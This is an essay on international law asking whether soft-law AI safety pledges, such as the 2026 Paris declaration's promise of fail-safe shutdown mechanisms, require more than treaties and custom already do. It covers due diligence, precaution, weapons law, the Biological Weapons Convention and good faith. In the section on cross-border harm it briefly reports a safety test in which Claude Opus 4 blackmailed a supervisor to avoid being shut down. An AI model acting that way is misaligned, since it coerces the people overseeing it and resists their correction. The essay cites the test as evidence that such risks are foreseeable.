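# Can soft-law AI safety commitments require more than existing international law does?

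## What does it mean for soft law to "require" something?

International lawyers use the term "soft law" for written norms that states or companies accept without intending to take on a legal duty. Examples include summit declarations, codes of conduct and most UN General Assembly resolutions. Governments and AI companies have done much of their joint work on AI safety through soft law, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the Frontier Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. These texts use treaty-like words such as "commit" and "ensure", which makes it hard to tell what they require and of whom.

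A state that has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must not make civilians the object of an attack. The ban applies to any weapon, from a rifle to a drone that picks its own targets. A second rule, for comparison, comes from a declaration that a group of states and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The text circulates as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment extends to training and to use inside the company.

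Both rules tell somebody what to do. But a state whose army deliberately shells a market full of civilians has broken international law and owes reparation, while a developer that signed in Paris and then trains a model it has no means of stopping has broken its word. The training may also have broken a national law, but it would have done so whether or not the developer had signed.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

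A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and develops from general state practice that states accept as law (*opinio juris*). It can bind a state that never signed a treaty. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, is both treaty law and custom, so it binds countries that have not joined Protocol I. A duty from either source counts as an existing obligation.

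Soft law is harder to define. The Swiss international lawyer Daniel Thürer calls it "more of a catchword" than a legal concept. Thürer (2009), in *Soft Law*, describes it as non-binding rules that states and other subjects of international law produce and that still have some legal relevance. He excludes codes that private companies write for themselves. The Paris shutdown promise only partly fits that definition, because companies make it, but in a text that heads of government also signed. Gruchalla-Wesierski (1984), in *A Framework for Understanding “Soft Law”*, uses a much broader definition that includes treaty clauses too vague to enforce, such as a bare duty to consult. For AI, it makes sense to include company promises, since they appear in the same text as those of governments, but to exclude the vague treaty clauses, since they are binding even if they demand little.

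Four more terms come up constantly in arguments about AI commitments:

- International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules oblige fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to take precautions when they attack.
- Good faith is the duty to perform and interpret a treaty honestly and with regard to its purpose.
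- Due diligence is the duty to take the measures one can reasonably expect of a state to prevent a harm. A state that took them has met the duty even if the harm happens anyway.
- A design restriction is a rule on how someone must or must not build a system, as opposed to a rule on how to use it or on what results it may have.

The ban on attacking civilians restricts use, while the Paris promise at least partly restricts design, because a developer has to build the shutdown mechanism before anyone can use it.

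Treaties sometimes restrict design. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids its parties to use remotely delivered anti-personnel mines that lack a self-destruct mechanism. This mechanism is a kind of off switch, and the requirement to include it is legally binding on those states. So we cannot tell whether a provision is binding from what it requires.

### Asking for conduct and creating a duty

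The word "require" has two senses here. In the first, a soft-law text requires whatever its signatories ask of one another in it. They need no legal power to ask, and international law sets no upper limit on what they can ask for, as long as it is lawful. They could ask for a shutdown mechanism, a ten-year pause or an end to all models above a certain size.

In the second sense, to require something is to create a legal duty. A state that breaks such a duty commits a wrong, even if it has since changed its mind about the rule, and the injured state can claim reparation. A state has such a duty only if it has consented to it or a rule of custom imposes it, so writing the rule down is not enough.

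Much of the dispute about AI declarations comes from confusing these senses of "require". A diplomat who objects that a declaration "cannot go beyond existing law" is right about legal duties but wrong about requests. A campaigner who accuses a company of violating its "obligations" under a summit text mistakes a request for a legal duty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris text lacks teeth, and noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. The missing limits mean that the text asks for too little, but "no teeth" can also mean that nothing happens to a signatory who ignores it. Stricter wording would fix only the first problem, and turning the same words into a treaty would fix only the second.

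Soft law can ask for more than existing law requires, but a declaration cannot by its own force create a legal duty to do more. The difficult cases are the exceptions, where a promise turns out to be legally binding or helps a new rule of customary international law to form.

### Why the duty needs consent

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch. The two states submitted the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that entitled it to prosecute. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule prohibited it.

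In 1927 the Court agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from the states' own free will, which they express in conventions or in usages they generally accept as law. A court therefore may not presume a restriction on their independence without finding a rule that imposes it. The judges found no rule that prohibited the prosecution, so Turkey won.

Lawyers often shorten this to the slogan that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. By that logic, if a state wants to build an AI model without a shutdown mechanism, the burden is on whoever objects to identify a rule against it.

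The main criticism is that this gives consent too much weight. The criticism dates from the judgment itself, which was decided by the president's casting vote after the judges divided equally. Judge Loder, in dissent, held that a state cannot extend its criminal law to what a foreigner does in foreign territory. He expressly called that limit "a logical principle of law" rather than a custom. If he was right, some limits follow simply from the coexistence of independent states, without anyone having to agree to them first.

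The majority was closer to this than the slogan suggests. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it, so there the acting state must point to a rule that allows its conduct. The parties had also framed the question in Turkey's favour by agreeing to ask whether it had acted *contrary* to international law, although the Court thought the nature of that law led to the same starting point. *Lotus* is therefore decent support for the narrow claim that whoever says a new limit binds a state must identify where the limit comes from, but poor support for the broader idea that states may do anything they like to one another until a treaty stops them.

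*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) is a more direct authority on weapons. The case concerned American support for the contra rebels and attacks on Nicaraguan ports. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice refused to consider the complaint, saying in paragraph 269 that international law does not limit the level of a state's armaments, except through rules which that state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for all states without exception.

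The word "level" in paragraph 269 refers to how heavily a state arms itself. The Court was not asked how a weapon must work, so quoting the paragraph in debates on autonomous weapons involves an inference from quantity to design. The inference is fairly natural, because if a state may own as many missiles as it likes, an unwritten rule about the software inside them would need some evidence of its own. The freedom does not extend to how a state uses its weapons. In the same judgment the Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had broken customary law by failing to make known where it had laid mines.

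The case also shows that political pledges and legal duties can exist without each other. The United States accused Nicaragua of breaking political pledges it had made to the Organization of American States. The Court answered that even if such a pledge had amounted to a legal commitment, the United States could not have insisted on its fulfilment, because Nicaragua had made it to the Organization. But the Court added that Nicaragua could not violate human rights with impunity merely because it had made no legal commitment to the Organization to respect them.

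### Why states choose a form that does not bind

Even if consent is all it takes to be bound, states often have practical reasons not to give it. Gruchalla-Wesierski, who wrote mainly about economic agreements, notes that many governments need their parliament's approval to ratify a treaty, that federal states often need their provinces' approval as well, and that treaties are hard to leave. The executive can enter or leave a non-binding text on its own, and it avoids legal sanctions. Thürer adds that other states condemn a breach of soft law less swiftly and less severely. He also observes that governments hesitate to bind themselves when they cannot foresee where a technology is going, which applies to AI. Companies cannot become parties to an ordinary treaty between states, so there is little alternative to soft law for a text that both OpenAI and Norway would sign. Thürer notes that states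 sometimes comply better with a soft norm than with a hard one, so choosing a non-binding text does not mean that signatories will ignore it.

The Paris signing shows how simple the procedure is. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states, with a note that the text remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, dated the next day, named nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Even so, according to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

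Informality can also make it unclear what the signatories agreed to. The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, and the Canadian version does not. The parties to a treaty settle on an authentic text to establish which wording counts, but here a reader can only compare web pages.

### Repeating the law, spelling it out, going further

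Whether a text binds is a separate question from how its content compares with binding law. For most purposes, a commitment can be described as *restating* that law, *specifying* it or *adding* to it.

A state that belongs to Protocol I restates the law if it declares that it will never direct an AI weapon at civilians, because it gives up nothing it was free to do before. It specifies the law if it declares that it will meet its duty of precaution by testing each targeting system in the kind of terrain where its army will use it, provided it remains free to choose another method that works as well. It adds to the law if it promises never to field a weapon that selects its own targets, when the law would have allowed at least some such weapons. The hard cases concern good faith, which may already rule out some designs that no treaty mentions, and they need a stricter test than this.

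None of the three words describes legal force. The mines protocol added a design restriction that binds its parties. A declaration can restate the ban on attacking civilians, and a government that later disowns the declaration is still bound by the ban. Which of the three words fits the Paris shutdown promise depends on what the law already requires of states when companies on their territory build powerful models, and that can't be determined from the declaration itself.

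## What does international law already require of states on AI?

No treaty with worldwide membership specifically addresses frontier models. To work out what France owed other countries on 8 November 2026, the day before the Paris signing, one has to take duties that states accepted for other reasons and ask what each implies for a company that trains a model. Those duties do apply to AI. Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo pointed out in the online law journal Just Security in 2024 that a few international rules concern one technology, such as radio broadcasting, but most are general enough to cover new ones. For instance, the International Court of Justice has affirmed that international humanitarian law and the ban on the use of force apply to all weapons, whatever technology they use.

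It is less clear how much these duties require. Most require a state to take care but let it choose how. Only a few apply to how developers build AI systems.

### Harm that crosses a border

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

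*Corfu Channel* is a good starting point for AI because the court held Albania responsible for its own inaction, without requiring proof that it controlled whoever did the damage. The duty Albania breached is customary, so it binds every state. Later environmental cases developed it into a duty of due diligence to prevent significant cross-border harm.

Dias applied the duty to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* (2025). In her view, international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty covers harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as governments, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

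A binding duty of care over AI is only arguable, because the precedents concern mines, smelter fumes and river pollution. When a UN group of experts drew up norms for state behaviour in computer networks in 2015, it put a sentence very like the one from *Corfu Channel* into a list of voluntary norms. A government that denies any binding duty of care in this field can point to that list. The list does not prove the government right, since a voluntary text can repeat a binding rule, but it does show that states have not settled the matter.

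If the duty exists, it covers the development of AI as well as its use. States could choose how to meet it, for example by licensing developers, testing models before release, requiring companies to protect their models from theft, or combining these measures. A safety standard that many states have endorsed can raise the level of care that counts as reasonable, but a state that reaches that level by other means still meets the duty.

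Dias wrote her article to accompany the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, holds that governments must already respect one another's sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights when they use or regulate AI agents. It says the gaps are weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national laws. Just Security adds two more gaps. An agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee, while agents may behave unpredictably.

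The point about foreseeability seems overstated. A government can foresee that AI agents will sometimes break into servers without predicting which ones. Dias herself cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4, in a test, blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Each published result like this makes it harder for a government to claim that it was surprised. The enforcement gap is more serious, because no court has automatic jurisdiction over a dispute between, say, Brazil and the United States about a careless developer. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) respond to technology leaders' warnings about AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

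### The argument that states must already regulate dangerous AI

The most ambitious claim about existing law comes from three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal obligation, today, to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every state must protect human life, including against private companies and against dangers that no human directs.
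2. A state owes this protection to people abroad as well, if the danger originates on its territory.
3. Where the possible harm is serious and irreversible, a state may not wait for scientific certainty before it acts.
4. Advanced AI may cause such harm, though experts disagree about the likelihood.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now.

States have a well-established duty to protect life. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, and in regional treaties, and Druzin and colleagues hold that it is also customary law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says the duty requires "adequate measures of protection, including continuous supervision". The Committee's list of threats includes industrial accidents and disease, and the European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to mudslides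 that hit a Russian town. It would therefore be hard to argue that the duty doesn't cover a rogue AI system because no person was in charge of it.

It is less certain that this duty extends to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people outside their borders. They think this clearly covers AI. But the European Court of Human Rights takes a narrower view. In 2024 it declined to hear a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other states over greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. By that reasoning, a Norwegian could not complain to the European Court that Britain had let a developer take reckless risks. Norway would have to raise the matter itself, under the duty states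 owe each other to prevent cross-border harm.

A state's duty to act also depends on how much evidence of danger it has. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about whether the police should have stopped a teacher who killed a pupil's father, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk" to identified people. Under that test, nobody could demand that a state act against the risk of extinction from AI until the danger was close, which might be too late. The article quotes a diplomat from Vanuatu who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when making the same complaint in the 1991 climate negotiations.

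Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle to lower the threshold. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shall not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea drew on the principle to explain what a state owes when it sponsors a company that mines the deep seabed. It found that the state's due diligence extends to cases where the science is thin but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". AI would probably meet this test. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These opinions do not establish the danger, but they are more than speculation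 by outsiders.

### Does precaution carry the argument?

Lawyers often cite the precautionary principle but disagree on whether it is law. Several environmental treaties include it, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a trend towards making it customary international law. But the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", and a WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues, who report these positions, take the broader view that it also applies elsewhere, citing its spread into public health, chemicals and biotechnology.

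Some of the strongest support Druzin and colleagues offer for an actual obligation comes from the courts of the European Union, which apply EU law and cannot settle what customary international law requires of the United States or China. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights invoked precaution and found that Romania had failed to assess the risks of a gold mine and to inform the people living nearby. But the mine used cyanide, a known poison, and had already had a serious spill. Human extinction through AI has no such record, and Druzin and colleagues themselves place it among the risks whose existence scientists dispute.

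Even lawyers who accept the precautionary principle disagree about what it does. On a weaker reading, which James Crawford described, it justifies early regulation but does not require it, so it cannot be used against a government that prefers to do nothing. This reading does help a government that wants to keep an AI product off its market and fears a trade complaint. In the *Asbestos* case, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

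The conclusion of *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* does not require precaution to be a free-standing rule. The Seabed Disputes Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, and few people doubt that due diligence is law. The best defense of the conclusion would drop the claim about a general principle and argue that a careful government does not ignore a plausible warning of mass death.

That version is limited, because due diligence lets states choose the means. It supports a duty to assess the risk, supervise developers and keep the rules up to date. It may also support a duty to share information, since in the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about risks as a matter of "prudence and caution". Due diligence does not require a particular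 shutdown mechanism or a pause in training.

One of Druzin and colleagues' demands would leave governments far less choice. They argue that developers should bear the burden of proof, so that no state authorises an AI product for sale until its potential effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Taken literally, this would keep most current AI off the market. It's also the demand with the least basis in law. They concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

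John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulation should wait until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while there is no consensus about the existential risk. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration refers to *cost-effective* measures, which means the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, not a weighing of safety against profit. They add that Cass Sunstein, the precautionary principle's most influential critic, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This seems a fair answer to the claim that governments may do nothing, though it also confirms that a state may pick the cheapest measure that works.

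A government that hosts frontier developers and has never examined the risk is in a weak legal position. One that requires testing and incident reports, but not an off switch, can reasonably argue that it has complied with international law.

### Weapons and war

The law of armed conflict deals more directly with the development of technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and India have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

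How strict an Article 36 review is depends on the rules it applies, one of which forbids attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Suppose tests show that a target-recognition system confuses ambulances with troop carriers in heavy dust. The reviewers should conclude that the army may not let it select vehicles in those conditions, and the army then has to improve the system or restrict where it operates. Article 36 does not specify how to run the tests, and it does not require a state to publish the result.

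The rules on attack apply to the people who plan or decide on an attack, who must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These rules govern how AI is used and affect its design only indirectly, because they don't set requirements for what suppliers build. For example, a commander who receives a list of targets from software, with no indication of where each one came from, will find it hard to verify them, which gives the army a reason to buy different software.

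A broader duty comes from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which practically every state has joined. The parties undertake to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) presents this as a due diligence duty that starts before any fighting. On this reading, states must take all reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations throughout the life of a military AI system, from design to operation. This is persuasive for a state's own forces, because a flaw discovered only on the battlefield may be discovered too late to prevent a violation. States disagree about whether the article also makes them answerable for how others fight, which matters for a state whose companies export targeting software. The United States denies that it does.

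### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, written with laboratories in mind, contains the clearest treaty duty to control what private people do with a dangerous technology. Under Article IV, each party must take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Nearly all states are parties, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 separately requires every state to outlaw such weapons in private hands.

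Prohibiting and preventing are separate duties. To *prohibit*, a state must have a ban in its legal system. A party that leaves private bioweapons work legal has broken the treaty, however good its other precautions are. To *prevent*, a state must judge which measures are necessary, and these may include measures on AI. The convention bans weapons and the agents in them, not general-purpose language models. But if a government knew that a model could guide an amateur through producing a pathogen and did nothing, it would have trouble arguing that it had taken the necessary measures.

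The convention again leaves open what a state must do. A state could require developers to filter their training data or block certain answers, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Some of these measures are design restrictions, and a state might have to adopt one if nothing else worked. The convention also protects the exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes, so a blanket ban on AI in biology would raise its own legal problem.

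### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty deals with AI by name, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eleven member states had signed the convention by 2025, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel, but no state had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states, to enter into force. Until a treaty is in force for a state, signing it only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

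The convention requires its parties to make sure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In principle this includes design. Parties must also set up ways to identify and reduce risks, and must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though they do not have to impose one.

Stoyanova traces the breadth of these duties to an early choice by the drafters. A 2020 study for the Council of Europe had weighed an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations, against a framework convention that would leave states "a considerable margin of discretion". The arguments for a framework were that detailed rules might be premature, that more states would join, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. She maintains that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because courts can use principles such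 as transparency and oversight when they interpret human rights law. That may prove right over time, but abstract obligations give little guidance to a regulator who has to decide this year whether a model needs an off switch.

In her reading of the negotiating documents, the drafts became less protective as the talks went on, especially in their treatment of companies. The final text applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must "address" the risks, but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking other appropriate measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and the country's democratic institutions.

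The only treaty on AI also mostly exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Paris shutdown promise expressly covers training and use inside the company, so it applies largely to activities that the treaty does not cover.

### Where companies stand

Nearly all of these duties bind only states. Druzin and colleagues, who want the law to require more, accept that human rights law does not legally oblige private companies to guard against existential risk. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call on companies to avoid harming human rights and to address the harm they cause, but international law leaves companies free to decide how far to follow them. The Partnership on AI therefore appeals to companies' self-interest, arguing that they benefit from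 aligning with global standards.

International law reaches a developer through national or EU law. The state takes on the duty and passes a law that the developer must obey. These laws differ by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to build in a full shutdown capability before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If a state passes no law, it may be in breach of its international duties even though the developer on its territory has breached none.

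War is the main exception. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo note in *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) that many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use. This draws company staff into operations, and international humanitarian law (IHL) has direct consequences for them. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an engineer who adjusts targeting software during an attack may be doing that. Company property can also become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Bruun and Bo report that Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, although they provided a wide range of civilian services.

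Losing protection is a risk for a company, not a breach of duty. International criminal law does impose duties, but on people. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch, the owner of a pest-control firm, and his deputy to death. They had supplied the gas Zyklon B to concentration camps knowing that the SS was using it to kill prisoners. Today an executive who knowingly supplied an AI system for the purpose of war crimes could face trial at the International Criminal Court, though the court has no power to try the company.

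## How far does good faith reach into the design of an AI system?

Most of the duties that already apply to AI let the state decide how to engineer its systems. Good faith could narrow that freedom. The argument is that a state that has promised to spare civilians cannot honestly build a weapon that nobody can stop, so it has already promised an off switch even though no treaty mentions one. If this is right, a declaration that calls for off switches on weapons requires nothing beyond existing law.

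### Performing and reading a treaty in good faith

The basic rules on good faith are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 31(1) requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. France and the United States have not joined the Convention, but courts treat both rules as customary law, so the rules apply to those states as well.

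Both articles apply only to treaties, so Article 26 does not oblige anyone to carry out the Paris Declaration in good faith if that text is purely political. Good faith can affect the design of an AI system only through a duty that the state already has, for example under Additional Protocol I.

The duty of good faith in Article 26 can affect how a treaty must be carried out, as a dispute over dams on the Danube shows. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the river. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that both had broken the law and that the treaty was still in force, but it did not order anyone to build the missing dam. The court reasoned that good faith meant the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over its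 literal application. Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, had to negotiate a solution that served the treaty's aims, including navigation and environmental protection, and took current environmental standards into account.

In that case, good faith loosened a design rule that the parties had written down, so the claim that it can impose a design rule they never wrote goes a step further.

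The best support for that step is that good faith forbids evasion. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, considered adding that a party must not act to frustrate a treaty's purpose, but left this out because it thought Article 26 already implied it. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ found by twelve votes to three that American attacks and a trade embargo were calculated to deprive a 1956 friendship treaty of its object and purpose. A government that designed a weapon so that its officers could never find out whether a target was civilian would invite the same accusation.

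The limit comes from another case about the war in Nicaragua. In *Border and Transborder Armed Actions*, the ICJ (1988) had to decide whether it could hear Nicaragua's complaint that Honduras was sheltering and helping the contra rebels. Honduras argued that Nicaragua had committed itself to the Contadora regional peace process in a declaration of May 1986, and that "elementary considerations of good faith" prevented Nicaragua from suing until that process had ended.

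The judges agreed that good faith governs how states create and perform legal obligations, but added that it is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". They did not decide whether the declaration had created a commitment, because they found that the original peace process had already ended when Nicaragua sued. The Court rejected the objection and unanimously agreed to hear the case.

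The ICJ treated another broad principle similarly in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that sustainable development guides the interpretation of the climate treaties but does not in itself create specific rights and obligations.

Some scholars give principles a larger role in making law. In *Principles as Sources of International Law (With Special Reference to Good Faith)*, Kolb (2006) distinguishes good faith as a state of mind from good faith as an open-ended legal standard, and describes general principles as "norm-sources". On this view, judges might develop a rule on weapons design from good faith. Currently, though, a government cannot tell from the principle alone whether it must fit a radio receiver to a drone. Anyone who claims it must needs to identify an existing duty that a drone without a receiver would defeat.

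### Duties of result and duties of conduct

Whether a duty applies to design depends partly on its type. A duty of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome, while a duty of conduct requires it to make its best efforts. In the climate opinion, the ICJ explained that a state breaches a duty of conduct if it fails to use "all means at its disposal". A state that does use them has complied even if the effort fails. The duty to publish a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions is one of result, and the duty to cooperate in developing cleaner technology is one of conduct.

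Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the duty to *prohibit* private bioweapons work is roughly an obligation of result, while the duty to *prevent* it is roughly an obligation of conduct. If a competent inspection service misses a secret laboratory, therefore, that does not prove that the state broke its duty to prevent.

A duty of result is stricter than a duty of conduct, but it often gives engineers more freedom, because if the outcome is right, nobody needs to ask how the state achieved it. Under a duty of conduct, a court examines the precautions themselves, which may include the way a system works. The judges also warned that the line between the two duties is not always sharp. They said that a state with a duty to adopt climate policies cannot adopt just any policy as a formality, because the policy must be able to achieve its goal. By the same reasoning, a government cannot satisfy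 a duty to supervise AI developers by opening an office with no staff.

The Court connects "all means at its disposal" to due diligence, so the phrase does not make every available safety feature compulsory. A state with two equally good safeguards can choose either without being careless. Leaving out a cheap feature is harder to defend if it would prevent serious harm that the state's other precautions do not. Such a design can breach the duty even though the duty does not mention any technology.

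### The test in full

To classify a commitment, compare what it allows with what the law allows. The comparison has three steps:

1. Name the existing obligation, and check that it binds the state in question.
2. Work out, reading the obligation in good faith, which designs and uses it leaves open.
3. Look for a design or use that the obligation leaves open and the commitment rules out.

A commitment adds to the law if it rules out an alternative that the law allows. If it does not, it specifies the law when it names a means of meeting the legal obligation, and otherwise restates it. A commitment that names a means only specifies the law if it leaves equally effective lawful means open.

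Let *L* be the set of designs and uses that the law allows, and *C* the set that the commitment allows. The commitment requires more than the law whenever some member of *L* is not in *C*. One such member is enough, so the test can show that a commitment goes further than the law, but not whether the difference is large or worthwhile.

The design and the use have to be considered together, because a system that is unlawful in a city may be lawful at sea. The example in step three must be realistic, meaning that a competent legal adviser could approve it on plausible facts, even if other lawyers might disagree. An adviser who relies on a disputed reading of the obligation should say so, since the classification will be only as secure as that reading.

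Whether a commitment requires more than existing law can differ from one signatory to the next. For example, a promise never to use anti-personnel mines restates existing law for Norway, which is a party to the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning them, but goes beyond what the law requires of the United States, which is not a party.

### An off switch for a weapon

Suppose a declaration requires every weapon that guides itself after launch to have a way to deactivate it in time. Diplomats have debated such requirements for the rolling text, the working draft on autonomous weapons. The closest existing duty is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

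The article doesn't mention switches or radio links, and it assumes that somebody can still act. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated its understanding that this duty binds only people who have the authority to call off the attack and are actually able to do so. The statement appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross's record, *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. This is one state's reading, but it must be right about a gunner who has already fired a shell.

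Suppose a crew identifies an enemy tank in an open field and fires a homing missile that nobody can recall. If a civilian car turns into the field while the missile is in flight, the crew does not break Article 57(2)(b) by failing to stop it. The crew's duties to check the target and choose its weapon with care applied before it fired. If it also had an equally effective missile that it could recall, the duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low might have required it to use that one. But this duty does not oblige a state to buy recallable missiles. Armies have long used shells and rockets that nobody can recall, and states do not regard them as unlawful for that reason. On this point the declaration would go beyond existing law, because it would rule out a missile that has lawful uses.

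The second weapon is a drone that circles over a road for six hours and attacks any military truck its software recognises. The officer who launches it at noon knows that only soldiers are using the road. By four o'clock the soldiers have left, and families are fleeing in trucks that the army abandoned. Headquarters sees this on a video feed from another aircraft. It is now apparent that the trucks are not lawful targets, but headquarters cannot call off the drone, which has no receiver and enough fuel for two more hours.

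The government might rely on the British reading and argue that nobody had a duty to stop the drone because nobody had the practical possibility of doing so. The good-faith argument is strongest here, and it respects the 1988 limit because it applies to a duty that already exists. If a state can make an attack impossible to stop and then use that impossibility as a defence, its promise to stop unlawful attacks has very little effect.

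Wherever the attack starts, the officer will find it hard to show that a six-hour search, with no way of reacting to events on the ground, met the duty to take feasible precautions. A more careful government would argue that the attack starts only when the drone dives at a particular truck, so there was nothing to suspend at four o'clock. But the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and on this account they left verification to software that cannot tell a soldier's truck from a refugee's.

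The important difference between the two weapons is how long the facts can change after launch. Let *w* be the time between the first sign that a target is unlawful and impact, and *r* the time it takes to notice the sign, decide and stop the weapon. Deactivation comes in time only if *r* is smaller than *w*. For the missile, *w* cannot exceed forty seconds and will usually be much shorter. For the drone, *w* may be two hours, but it is only a few seconds if the sign appears after the drone has begun its dive.

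This does not mean that the law requires a radio switch on the drone. The army could set a timer that ends the search after fifteen minutes, while the officer's information is still fresh. It could also use sensors that recognise civilians and break off the attack, if tests showed they were reliable enough. A timer has an advantage over a radio link, because the enemy cannot jam it. A declaration specifies the law if it demands some timely way of ending a long search above a road that civilians use and accepts any equally effective method. If it insists on a radio link, it adds to the law in the drone's case too.

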